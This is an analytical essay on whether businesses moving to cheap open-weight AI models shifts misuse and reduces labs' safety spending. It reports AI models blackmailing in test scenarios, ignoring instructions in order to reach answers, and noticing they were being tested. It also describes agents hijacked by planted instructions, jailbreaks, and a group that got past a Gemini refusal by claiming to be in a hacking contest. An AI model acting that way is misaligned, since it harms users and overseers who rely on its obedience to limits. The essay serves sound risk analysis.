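In September 2025, NIST published CAISI's tests of three DeepSeek models. Under a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. If a response counts as a failure to stop the request, G was 0.86. Those results no longer describe the cheap models in general, since GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's malicious cyber requests even under the most effective public jailbreak CAISI used.

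The gap was reversed in one of Agarwal's tests, StrongREJECT, a fixed set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. A lower score means a model resisted better. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 0.032 and Kimi K3 0.048, compared with 0.053 for GPT-4o and 0.203 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts are public, so developers may have trained their models to refuse them. Still, a customer who moved from Sonnet to DeepSeek would have gained protection against this kind of misuse.

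The clearest weakness is in protection against cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), updated in August, reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. In a separate study, UK AISI found that safeguards barely affected its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but too inconsistently to hinder the testing.

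However, the Kimi K3 assessment can't give a value for G, because the institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to compare abilities. They established that Kimi K3 offered little protection in this area, but the figure for the endpoint a customer left has to come from other tests.

Fasano and colleagues did compare the two for GLM-5.3. In simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Taken literally, G was between 0.64 and 1. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, so an outside check is useful. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one by the security company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios.

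Z.ai had said it was adding systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the training comes with the download. Irregular tested the officially released weights, so its result suggests that the training was not very effective but is compatible with Z.ai running decent filters on its own service.

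### What the cheaper models can do

The danger from a model that attempts every attack is limited by its ability to carry them out. UK AISI and CAISI measured this ability on ExploitBench's full set of 41 flaws and in a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on the network takes 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table combines their results with more exact benchmark averages from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

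| Model | ExploitBench score | Tasks with full code execution, of 41 | Average step reached, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 | 17 |
| Leading US models | 76% | 20 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution (the institutes call it arbitrary code execution), the most serious outcome on the benchmark, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. But it did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most reliable closed models. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path that its builders had put there for the attacker to find, so a well-run bank would be much harder to attack successfully.

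The American scores also overstate what a criminal can do with a public American model, because the models were tested with system-level safeguards off. Suppose, using an invented figure, that those safeguards stop 95% of attempts. A model that achieves full code execution on 20 of 41 tasks without them would then do so for a criminal on about 2% of tasks, still more than Kimi K3's zero. On the network attack, a 70% success rate would fall to 3.5%, below Kimi K3's 10%. The example ignores retries, but it shows how a weaker model without effective safeguards can be more useful to a criminal for one job and less useful for another.

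GLM-5.3 weakens the argument, made by some commentators, that Kimi K3's failures are reassuring. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited Kimi K3's zero on code execution as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than a month after Kimi K3 came out, and Fasano and colleagues reported that, like Mythos Preview, it was strong at building complete exploits by itself. They also cited a September CAISI assessment that ranks it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In Irregular's tests, it completed three of the 13 attack scenarios at least once each, which is Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model.

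The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's safeguards may explain Kimi K3's weakness. A US official had accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, in this case Anthropic's. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive cyber requests, so Moonshot would have had few answers of that kind to copy. If this conjecture is right, safeguards at one endpoint also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to less-guarded ones. But a developer can also train those abilities without copying answers. Axios reported that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practice cyber tasks in controlled environments.

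Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are fairly close. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind the leading closed models on short cyber tasks and nearly seven on network attacks, and said the lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. For general ability, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. A dangerous ability that only models with safeguards have today may therefore be available without most of those safeguards by next summer. Defenders have until then to fix the vulnerabilities that the safeguarded models can find.

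Price matters to attackers as well as to businesses. UK AISI calculated that one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model made less progress on average than the other three, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for $85 and might need only one attempt to succeed.

### Risks to customers who mean no harm

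An honest company's main risk is agent hijacking. CAISI tests for this in a simulated office, where the agent works with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hides an attacker's instructions in one of these items, and graders check whether the agent carries out the attacker's task instead of its own.

In the 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. NIST reported that in the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over users' passwords. A business that moved its agents from a leading American model to DeepSeek at that time took on a much higher risk of having them hijacked.

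GLM-5.2 kept a clean record against public attacks in a fairly demanding test, in which CAISI used the most effective of 31 attacks for each combination of four attacker tasks and three hiding places. CAISI then ran an automated system that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model, but for only one task and hiding place. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the American closed models is therefore close to zero for a company whose attackers reuse what they find online, and larger for a company targeted by a skilled attacker.

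This protection should survive a change of host better than the others. CAISI added no filters to GLM-5.2, so the resistance had to come from the weights. However, CAISI used the compressed version that Z.ai seems to serve, and a host that compresses the model further might weaken its resistance. A company that still uses a DeepSeek model from 2025 also gets none of GLM-5.2's improvement.

An agent can also cause trouble without an attacker. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code it had memorized, but the model repeatedly output such code anyway to reach the right answer. This was harmless in the test, but ignoring an instruction not to delete records or email customers would do more harm. Pogorelec reports that Irregular advises businesses to test how reliably such models obey restrictions before giving them more access.

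Agarwal tested more serious misconduct with fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone. DeepSeek V4-Pro blackmailed someone in 98% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Kimi K3 did so in 4% of runs at Moonshot and in 22% or 26% at Together, depending on how Agarwal scored the answers. These figures are hard to apply to ordinary office work, partly because Kimi K3 wrote in 91% of the Together runs that it was being tested. They also don't cover DeepSeek v4 Flash, the smaller model that now handles most of Lindy's email traffic. In the November findings that named Airbnb and Cursor, the House committees warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

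## Whether misuse follows the customers who leave

An endpoint with weak safeguards does no extra harm if nobody dangerous moves to it, or if everybody dangerous was using it already. The argument that the customer shift increases misuse has four premises:

1. Cheaper endpoints stop fewer harmful requests.
2. When low prices draw customers away from safety-investing labs, some people with harmful aims move too.
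3. Those people would otherwise have stayed where a lab could stop them.
4. The attacks that succeed as a result are serious.

The first premise is true of many cheap endpoints, most clearly for cyberattacks. The other three premises are about what people do, and there is much less evidence for them.

### Attackers can already download the weights

The main objection is that the third premise is false for anyone determined to cause harm. Such a person could get a model without safeguards before any business left Anthropic. Anyone can download open-weight models, people have shared thousands of altered copies that no longer refuse harmful requests, and a criminal without the hardware can rent a model from a hosting company at the same price as everyone else. When a bank moves its loan summaries from Claude to Kimi, the criminal has the same choice of models as before. If the criminal would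 have used an open-weight model anyway, the bank's move does not shift any misuse.

Part of the objection applies even to criminals who do switch. The same low price might attract both the bank and a fraudster who uses Claude to write scam messages. The fraudster's switch counts toward the harm from the shift, because the fraudster is one of the customers who left. But the bank didn't cause it, and persuading the bank to return to Anthropic wouldn't bring the fraudster back. A business that wants to know whether its own move does harm should count only the misuse that happens because honest customers moved, which is probably much less than the misuse by everyone who left.

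Low prices also matter less to some criminals than to businesses. Someone paying with a stolen card doesn't care what tokens cost. An intruder who hopes to extort $100,000 from a company won't choose a model to save $84, the difference in cost between UK AISI's most and least expensive attempts on its simulated network. Price matters more for crimes that need a lot of text. A million personalized scam messages of 500 tokens each would cost $7,500 at $15 per million output tokens, but $150 at $0.30. If very few victims reply, that difference could decide whether the scam is profitable.

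The objection is strong, but it shows only that attackers could use open-weight models. Whether they do is a factual question.

### Which models attackers use

Some well-resourced attackers have kept using guarded models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. According to Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026), an operation linked to Iran used Claude to help target US naval forces. Governments and spyware companies can afford to run large open-weight models on their own servers, where no lab could monitor them, yet some used Anthropic's models.

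They probably did so because Claude worked better or was easier to use. In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes, for example, a state-sponsored group that connected outside tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and turned it into a platform for autonomous attacks. A group that downloads only a model's weights has to set up an agent around them first. If attackers stay with a safeguarded hosted model because it is more capable and convenient, a lower price elsewhere won't move them until the cheaper model is good enough for the job.

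Attackers may soon be able to switch from Claude without losing much capability. Those in Anthropic's September report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of copying Claude's outputs. By July, GLM-5.2 had nearly matched Opus 4.8 on one test of agents. An attacker who uses Opus for its ability could therefore make the same calculation as Lindy, with less reason to worry about how customers feel.

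OpenAI and Google have found attackers who were interested in more than one model. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had banned Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to help with phishing and malware, and that had also asked it what more they could automate with DeepSeek. A month later, Google described malware used by APT28, a Russian state hacking group, that got its commands from an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's hosting service. But Google also described a China-linked group that kept using Gemini after the model refused to help. The group claimed to be in a hacking contest, and Gemini then gave it useful answers.

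As these cases show, not all attackers have moved to open-weight models, so some misuse still happens at endpoints where a lab can stop it. Some attackers had already begun using or considering cheap models by 2025, before most of the customer shift, so they weren't following the businesses that left in 2026.

### What the labs can't see

The reports can't show how many attackers use each kind of model, because a lab sees only the misuse of its own services. Suppose 100 criminal groups use Claude and Anthropic catches 40 of them. It will have the same 40 cases to publish whether ten or 10,000 other groups are running downloaded models. Mishcon de Reya adds that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched, so the reports may miss the more capable groups.

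Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to write malware and 6.5% had used it to move through networks they had already entered. These percentages are based only on Claude users who were caught, and could be quite different for people who chose DeepSeek or who used Claude carefully enough to avoid detection.

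Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable and new, and warned that they "aren't typical misuse," so the number of spies and fraudsters in it doesn't show which group was larger. Trends are just as hard to interpret, because even if attackers left Claude for open-weight models, Anthropic might find more attackers if its detection improved at the same time.

Evidence from the attacks themselves avoids part of this problem. Investigators could tell that APT28 used Qwen without help from a company monitoring the account, because the malware contained the requests it sent to the model. But most uses of AI leave no such trace. A phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it, and neither does a program written with a model's help if it doesn't call the model when it runs.

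### Opportunists and default models

One reply to the objection is that many people who misuse AI aren't determined. A person with a grudge or a half-formed plan for a scam may use whichever model is most convenient, and if it refuses, they may give up instead of learning to run another. Downloadable weights hardly matter for such people, but an app's default model could matter a lot.

The companies that sell AI apps often choose this default. When Lindy moved its traffic to DeepSeek, any customer who was using Lindy to send scam emails moved too, without comparing prices or even noticing. The same goes for programmers using Cursor when it introduced a model built on Moonshot's. This is the most direct way an honest company's decision can displace misuse. The app company can still monitor its own users and close their accounts, but those users no longer face the old lab's filters and investigators.

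However, the safeguard gap is probably smaller for opportunists than for skilled attackers, because opportunists are more likely to make the kind of openly malicious requests that GLM-5.2 usually refused in CAISI's tests. Skilled attackers would gain more from a weakly guarded endpoint, but they are also the most likely to have found one already. Multiplying the average number of displaced users by the average gap therefore tends to exaggerate the harm.

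People with demanding tasks don't always accept the default, either. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, where cheap local models are easy to get. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude account bans, describes how users there buy accounts on shopping sites and through Telegram, or pay relay services to forward their requests. Some study which network addresses, payment cards and computer settings are least likely to get them banned. Most seem to be programmers, not criminals, but if they will go to this much trouble to use a better model, some criminals presumably will too. Those criminals won't leave Claude merely because other customers do.

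### Demand from honest businesses makes hosting easier

Demand from legitimate customers can also give criminals better options. Hosting companies spread the cost of their machines and engineers over all their customers, so a lone criminal who can't easily run a model as large as Kimi K3 can rent a little time on a host's machines. More business also attracts more hosts, some of which may check their customers less carefully. The objection depends on the criminal's choices staying the same when a bank moves its work, which is nearly true for one bank but may not be for thousands of companies moving together.

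How much this matters depends on how many companies would be hosting models if customers had not left safety-investing labs. If, for illustration, a quarter of the 131 companies running models for OpenRouter's customers exist only because of that shift, about 98 would exist without it, and a criminal needs only one careless host. Much of the demand for open-weight models is also for work that no lab ever had, and that work would support many hosts even if every lab had kept its customers.

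Lower prices would add little misuse where the price is already trivial. If extra demand halved the $1.19 cost of using DeepSeek V4-Pro for one attempt on UK AISI's simulated network, an attacker would save about 60 cents. Extra demand could matter more for a new model that only two or three companies can afford to host. If those companies offer it only because businesses want it, the businesses' demand has given criminals access to a model that the criminals couldn't have run themselves. Separately, customers' payments may help developers with weaker safeguards build stronger models.

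### What labs lose sight of

A safety-investing lab can investigate suspicious users as well as refuse their requests. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators use detection tools and tips from partners to look for worrying activity. They then work out what the people were doing and, where the evidence allows, who they are. They ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the company's defenses. In the September cases, Anthropic also shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it judged this appropriate. If the same people run a model on their own machines, no provider has anything to investigate. A hosting company could investigate its users, but it may not have the staff or the wish to.

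An investigation can limit the damage from attacks that get past the safeguards, but this changes the usage calculation only slightly. Suppose the lab stops 90% of attempts, later warns the victims of 30% of the attacks it missed, and each warning halves the damage. The average harm from a missed attack then falls by 15%. If the new endpoint stops 20% of attempts and warns nobody, the extra harm from moving one attempt there rises from 0.70 to 0.715 times the harm of an unmitigated attack, or by about 2%. The increase is small because the lab misses only 10% of attempts.

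Investigating the attempts that a lab *did* stop may be worth more. The police might identify a criminal who would otherwise have tried again with another model, or another lab might recognize the same method on its own service. These benefits extend to attacks at other endpoints, so A × G × H leaves them out. Their size is unknown, because a lab that reports an attempt to the authorities may not learn whether they used the report, and nobody can count the attacks that an arrest prevented.

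Anthropic loses sight of misuse only when people with harmful aims leave. If a bank leaves, Anthropic no longer sees its loan documents, but it had no reason to report those. Anthropic already couldn't see an attacker who always used downloaded weights.

Monitoring can also be too slow to prevent the damage. CyberScoop reports that one intruder in Anthropic's September cases used a single stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic has sometimes been faster, at least with people copying its models' outputs. 袁 reports that the company banned some of their accounts less than two hours after they began.

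A request can also end up back at the lab the customer left. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of silently forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude. If so, a fraudster who switched to one of them might unknowingly still have faced Claude's safeguards. But Anthropic would have seen an account that forwarded many people's requests, which would make it much harder to identify the fraudster or ban only that person.

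### What Anthropic's 5% to 7% means

In October 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. The estimate appeared in the prospectus for its planned public share sale, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue for those months was $33.242 billion, so these customers paid roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate seems to measure how much of Anthropic's business comes from people who misuse Claude.

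The estimate reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) covers violations of usage policies or commercial terms, so it can include revenue from customers whose use wasn't dangerous. The usage policies forbid activities such as fraud and creating malware. The commercial terms forbid customers to resell Claude without permission or use it to build a competing model. Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer the service. The 5% to 7% could therefore include both a gang writing ransomware and a company that illegally sold access to a thousand honest programmers in Shanghai.

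Anthropic didn't identify the customers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), and the published accounts of the prospectus don't break down the revenue by type of violation. 袁 infers that users in China supplied a considerable part of it. That is plausible, since an unauthorized reseller pays for all its customers' usage, while a fraudster may need only a few dollars' worth of text. But 袁 gives no figures for the Chinese share, and the inference doesn't show how much of the revenue came from dangerous uses.

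Copying of Claude's outputs probably accounts for a small part of this revenue. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the largest campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. At an assumed price of $1 per exchange, which is probably too high, that comes to $151 million, less than a tenth of the lower estimate of $1.7 billion. Anthropic also accused six other Chinese labs of copying, but their campaigns were smaller. So most of the revenue must have come from resale, barred regions, dangerous use or other violations, in unknown proportions.

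The number of banned accounts doesn't show whether misuse follows the customers who leave either. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, according to 袁, it banned 11.4 million and reversed 42,000 of those bans after appeals. These totals include accounts of people in barred regions and people Anthropic believed to be under 18. One user who had expected a ban for being in China complained of being banned as a suspected minor instead. A banned person can also open another account and be banned again, so the number of people banned may be much smaller.

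Dangerous use could also be higher than the estimate, which leaves out violations that Anthropic never detected. The company said the figure might change as its monitoring improves. Still, the estimate shows that people can pay a safety-investing lab a great deal of money before the lab finds out that they are breaking its rules. This is a reason not to assume that a guarded endpoint stops 90% of dangerous users, although a lab may put more effort into finding a ransomware gang than an unauthorized reseller.

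Anthropic told investors it had expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September, and that this might slow its growth. Some customers it bans will presumably move to cheaper models, but misuse that follows a ban isn't an effect of the customer shift.

### A calculation with invented numbers

The following example combines the premises, using invented numbers. Suppose 100,000 accounts leave a safety-investing lab for a less-guarded endpoint, and the people behind 20 of them have seriously harmful aims. Fifteen already had another route to a less-guarded model or would have found one, perhaps after the lab banned them. The other five would have stayed with the lab. For these five, the chance of being stopped falls from 90% to 20%.

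On average, 0.5 of the five (10%) would have got through without the shift, and four (80%) get through with it, so the shift adds 3.5 unblocked users. Counting all 20 as displaced would give 14, which is four times too many.

The next table changes one input at a time. When the number of people with harmful aims changes, the share of them with another route stays at three-quarters.

| Change to the example | Extra unblocked users |
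|---|---|
| None | 3.5 |
| 1 million accounts leave, with the same share of harmful users | 35 |
| 2 people have seriously harmful aims | 0.35 |
| 200 people have seriously harmful aims | 35 |
| 19 of the 20 have another route | 0.7 |
| 5 of the 20 have another route | 10.5 |
| The old endpoint stops only 50% | 1.5 |
| The new endpoint stops 60% | 1.5 |
| The new endpoint stops nobody | 4.5 |

Changing several inputs together gives a much wider range, from 0.03 to 135 extra unblocked users. The low end comes from two harmful users, a 95% chance that each has another route, and a gap of 0.3. The high end comes from 200 harmful users, a 25% chance that each has another route, and a gap of 0.9.

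Better tests of safeguards would narrow this range only a little, because even the largest possible gap, 1, would raise the original result only from 3.5 to 5. The number of harmful users and the share with another route could each be wrong by a factor of ten, and nobody has measured either. Using Anthropic's 5% to 7% to estimate the number of harmful users would be a serious error, because it would treat a share of revenue as a share of accounts and every reseller as a danger. It would raise the number of harmful users from 20 to between 5,000 and 7,000, and the number of extra unblocked users from 3.5 to between 875 and 1,225.

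The example also gives all five displaced people the same gap. Suppose instead that four are opportunists who word their requests openly, and the new endpoint stops 70% of them. The fifth is a skilled attacker it never stops. If the old endpoint would have stopped 90% of both kinds, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.9, and the shift adds 1.7 unblocked users instead of 3.5.

How much harm these people do depends on who they are. Some attacks with AI are serious. *Anthropic's Misuse Report, Condensed to 117 Findings* (2026), an AI-written digest published under the name Kai Magnus on Daniel Miessler's website, summarizes the September cases and lists a breach at one software company that exposed roughly 200 of its customer organizations. But those attackers had put in considerable effort, and people like that are likely to have other routes. Opportunists are easier to displace and probably do less damage.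 The fourth premise is most plausible for criminals in between, who are skilled enough to attack a small, poorly defended company with a cheap model but have never bothered to look for such a model.

A few such criminals could account for most of the harm. Suppose the average of 3.5 extra users is made up of three fraudsters, who each steal $50,000, and a 50% chance of one intruder, who would do $2 million of damage. The expected loss is $1.15 million, including $1 million from the possible intruder. An analyst who counted the fraudsters perfectly but missed the intruder would find only 13% of the expected harm.

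## How customers' payments become safety work

Few of the customers who leave a safety-investing lab are dangerous, but the lab loses revenue from all of them. Whether this reduces safety work depends on how much revenue the lab loses, how far it cuts spending in response, and how much of the cut falls on safety. The accounts that Anthropic had to publish before it sold shares to the public in November 2026 help much with the questions about earnings and spending. It is harder to find out how much of a cut would fall on safety work.

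### Where a customer's dollar goes

Computing power is a lab's largest expense. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or 48 cents of each dollar (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Staff and all other costs took about 43 cents, which left 8 cents of operating profit. In the third quarter, revenue rose to $17 billion but operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so the company lost about 3 cents on each dollar. *The finances of AI*, by the research organization Epoch AI, put Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for that quarter at nearly $10 billion.

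These totals combine the computing power used to answer customers' requests with that used to develop and train models. Epoch AI separated the two for 2025, using figures from The Information. Anthropic's revenue that year was about $4.5 billion. Computing to answer customers' requests cost $2.7 billion, which left 40% of revenue as gross margin. Research and training used another $4.1 billion of computing, and staff and other costs came to $2.9 billion. Anthropic spent about $2.16 for every dollar its customers paid, and investors supplied the difference. Epoch AI calls these estimates somewhat speculative because they come from secondhand reports.

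Safety work falls somewhere within the research computing and staff costs, so investors paid for much of it in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion and its operating loss was only $693 million, according to Nolan. Operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, partly because some expenses, such as shares given to staff, aren't paid in cash. Customers now cover nearly all of Anthropic's costs, including its safety research, so lost sales could affect the safety budget more than they did a year ago.

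### Whether departures lower revenue

Anthropic is growing so fast that its accounts barely show departures. Net revenue retention usually compares what a group of customers pays now with what it paid a year earlier, counting customers who left as paying nothing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's was about 900% in September. Customers from a year earlier were therefore paying about nine times as much in total, even counting any who had moved to DeepSeek. Accounts can't show whether they would have paid ten times as much if there had been no cheap models.

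Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Cheap models may be part of the reason, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mostly blamed a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

According to Anthropic, price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That would be $2.4 billion a year if it lasted. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have been responsible. The lost revenue was from customers who stayed, some of whom might have left if prices had been higher, so the $600 million overstates Anthropic's net loss.

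A lab that is short of computing power may lose no revenue when a customer leaves, because it can give the chips to another customer. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand. Anthropic still seems to have been short of it over the summer, since it attributed its third-quarter loss partly to $5 billion of computing power rented on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Suppose a customer pays $1 million a year and the lab serves it with chips rented short-term for $900,000. If the customer leaves and the lab stops renting the chips, the lab is only $100,000 a year worse off.

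This protection works only while chips are scarce, and it works better against the loss of small customers than of very large ones. Nolan reports that Anthropic's five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That revenue was $33.2 billion, so they paid an average of about $1.7 billion each. If one of them left, many thousands of startups like Lindy couldn't quickly replace the lost revenue. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it for customers.

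Cheap models have therefore probably cost Anthropic some revenue, but nobody can tell how much.

### Reserves can absorb a bad year

Anthropic has enough money to keep spending through a bad year. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion. Other counts differ in what they include. Tully gives $122 billion of cash and short-term investments, and Nolan gives $146.6 billion at the end of September, including an available credit line.

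The November share sale then brought in $81.3 billion, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*. Some of this may not have gone to Anthropic, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) stated that existing shareholders would also sell shares and that the company would receive nothing from those sales. If Anthropic received the whole amount, it would have had roughly $212 billion, and a $5 billion shortfall in annual revenue would be 2.4% of that.

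With reserves of this size, managers don't have to cancel a research project after one quarter of disappointing sales. In the short run, pass-through (the fraction of each lost dollar that becomes a cut in spending) could be close to zero, apart from savings on chips. If a bank moved to Kimi, Anthropic could use a little of its $131 billion to cover the lost revenue instead of cutting alignment research the next month.

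### Why expected revenue still matters

Anthropic has promised to pay much more than it holds in reserves. Its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and spread over two decades according to Rijo. Tully found that 70% of the value of seven contracts, or $441 billion out of $630 billion, was non-cancellable. Anthropic owes that amount, about twice its reserves after the share sale, whether or not customers use the chips. According to Kai Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending.

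These contracts also affect what a lab can cut. A lab can't send back chips it has agreed to rent, so if revenue stays low for several years, it has to save on things it can still change, such as hiring. It would then be more likely to cut safety researchers' jobs than its spending on computing. But chips that customers no longer use would cost the same whether they sat idle or ran experiments, so a safety team could end up with fewer people and more computing power.

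Lenders and shareholders care about revenue years ahead. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt to an infrastructure program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled to a full year) was under $9 billion. Most of the debt paid for chips. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. Lenders had to believe that a fast-growing company with a short record would still be able to pay in 2031.

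Lenders charged more interest where they bore more of the risk that Anthropic would stop paying. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if that happened. The largest part of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the remaining $4.5 billion, which is unprotected, pays 8.5%. Lenders of the unprotected part also get their money back last, so the difference in rates doesn't reflect only their doubts about Anthropic. But if customers' departures made future revenue look less certain, new loans would become more expensive. One extra percentage point on $50 billion of new debt would cost $500 million a year.

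Shareholders value growth even more. At the offering price, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If that ratio held, each dollar of annual revenue that investors stopped expecting would reduce the company's value by about $22, and Anthropic would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money.

Pass-through can therefore exceed 100%. In 2025, Anthropic spent $2.16 for each dollar of revenue, and investors covered the difference because they expected growth. If they had supplied money in proportion to revenue, each lost dollar of revenue would have cut spending by $2.16. Investors probably wouldn't cut funding this way after one weak quarter, but they could if they concluded that cheap models had permanently taken a large part of the market.

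### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has less room for a shortfall. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months. Epoch AI says OpenAI committed to spending about that much on computing power alone in 2026. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which cites a leaked financial statement, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, or $2.60 of spending for each dollar from customers.

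Investors cover so much of OpenAI's spending that their reaction to a revenue shortfall matters more than the shortfall itself. They could cover it, as they have covered much larger losses, or they could lose patience. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending on computing was already reducing demand for its shares. If flat revenue made fundraising harder, OpenAI would have to cut spending, and unlike Anthropic, it doesn't have positive cash flow to limit the cuts.

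Google DeepMind doesn't depend on its own sales in this way, because its owner, Alphabet, can fund it from search advertising profits. Its main resource is computing power, which Google divides among DeepMind, outside customers who rent it, and other Google products. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The range is wide because Epoch is unsure how Google divides its computing power. If a customer stops using Gemini, Alphabet's managers decide whether DeepMind loses anything, and they might even give it chips that the customer had been using.

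Alphabet can also profit from customers who leave it for a rival. According to Rijo, Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, so part of what a former Gemini customer pays Anthropic may return to Google as cloud fees. Losing the same amount of revenue could therefore affect OpenAI's spending a lot, Anthropic's a little for now, and DeepMind's hardly at all.

### Attempts to measure safety's share

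Nobody outside the labs seems to have a reliable figure for their safety spending, partly because safety work isn't a separate business. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic explained that it keeps safety research inside the company because the work has both public benefit and commercial value. A researcher who makes Claude harder to hijack is doing safety work and also improving a product that banks pay for, so an accountant could reasonably count that salary as either safety or product spending.

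Counting a lab's publications is a way to gauge its safety work without seeing its accounts. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. Finke used a Google model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, about making models more capable, or about something else. Finke estimated that safety's share had fallen clearly over time at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at DeepMind, which is the opposite of what the labs' reputations would suggest.

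The count is a poor guide to budgets, as Finke acknowledged. It gives a short blog post the same weight as a project that took 20 people a year. A commenter on a copy of the post pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its alignment work on a separate site that the count missed, which could explain some of its apparent decline. Another commenter noted that labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. If a lab does ten secret capability projects for every safety paper, it will appear from its publications to work mostly on safety. DeepMind's figures also include a lot of scientific work that has little to do with Gemini.

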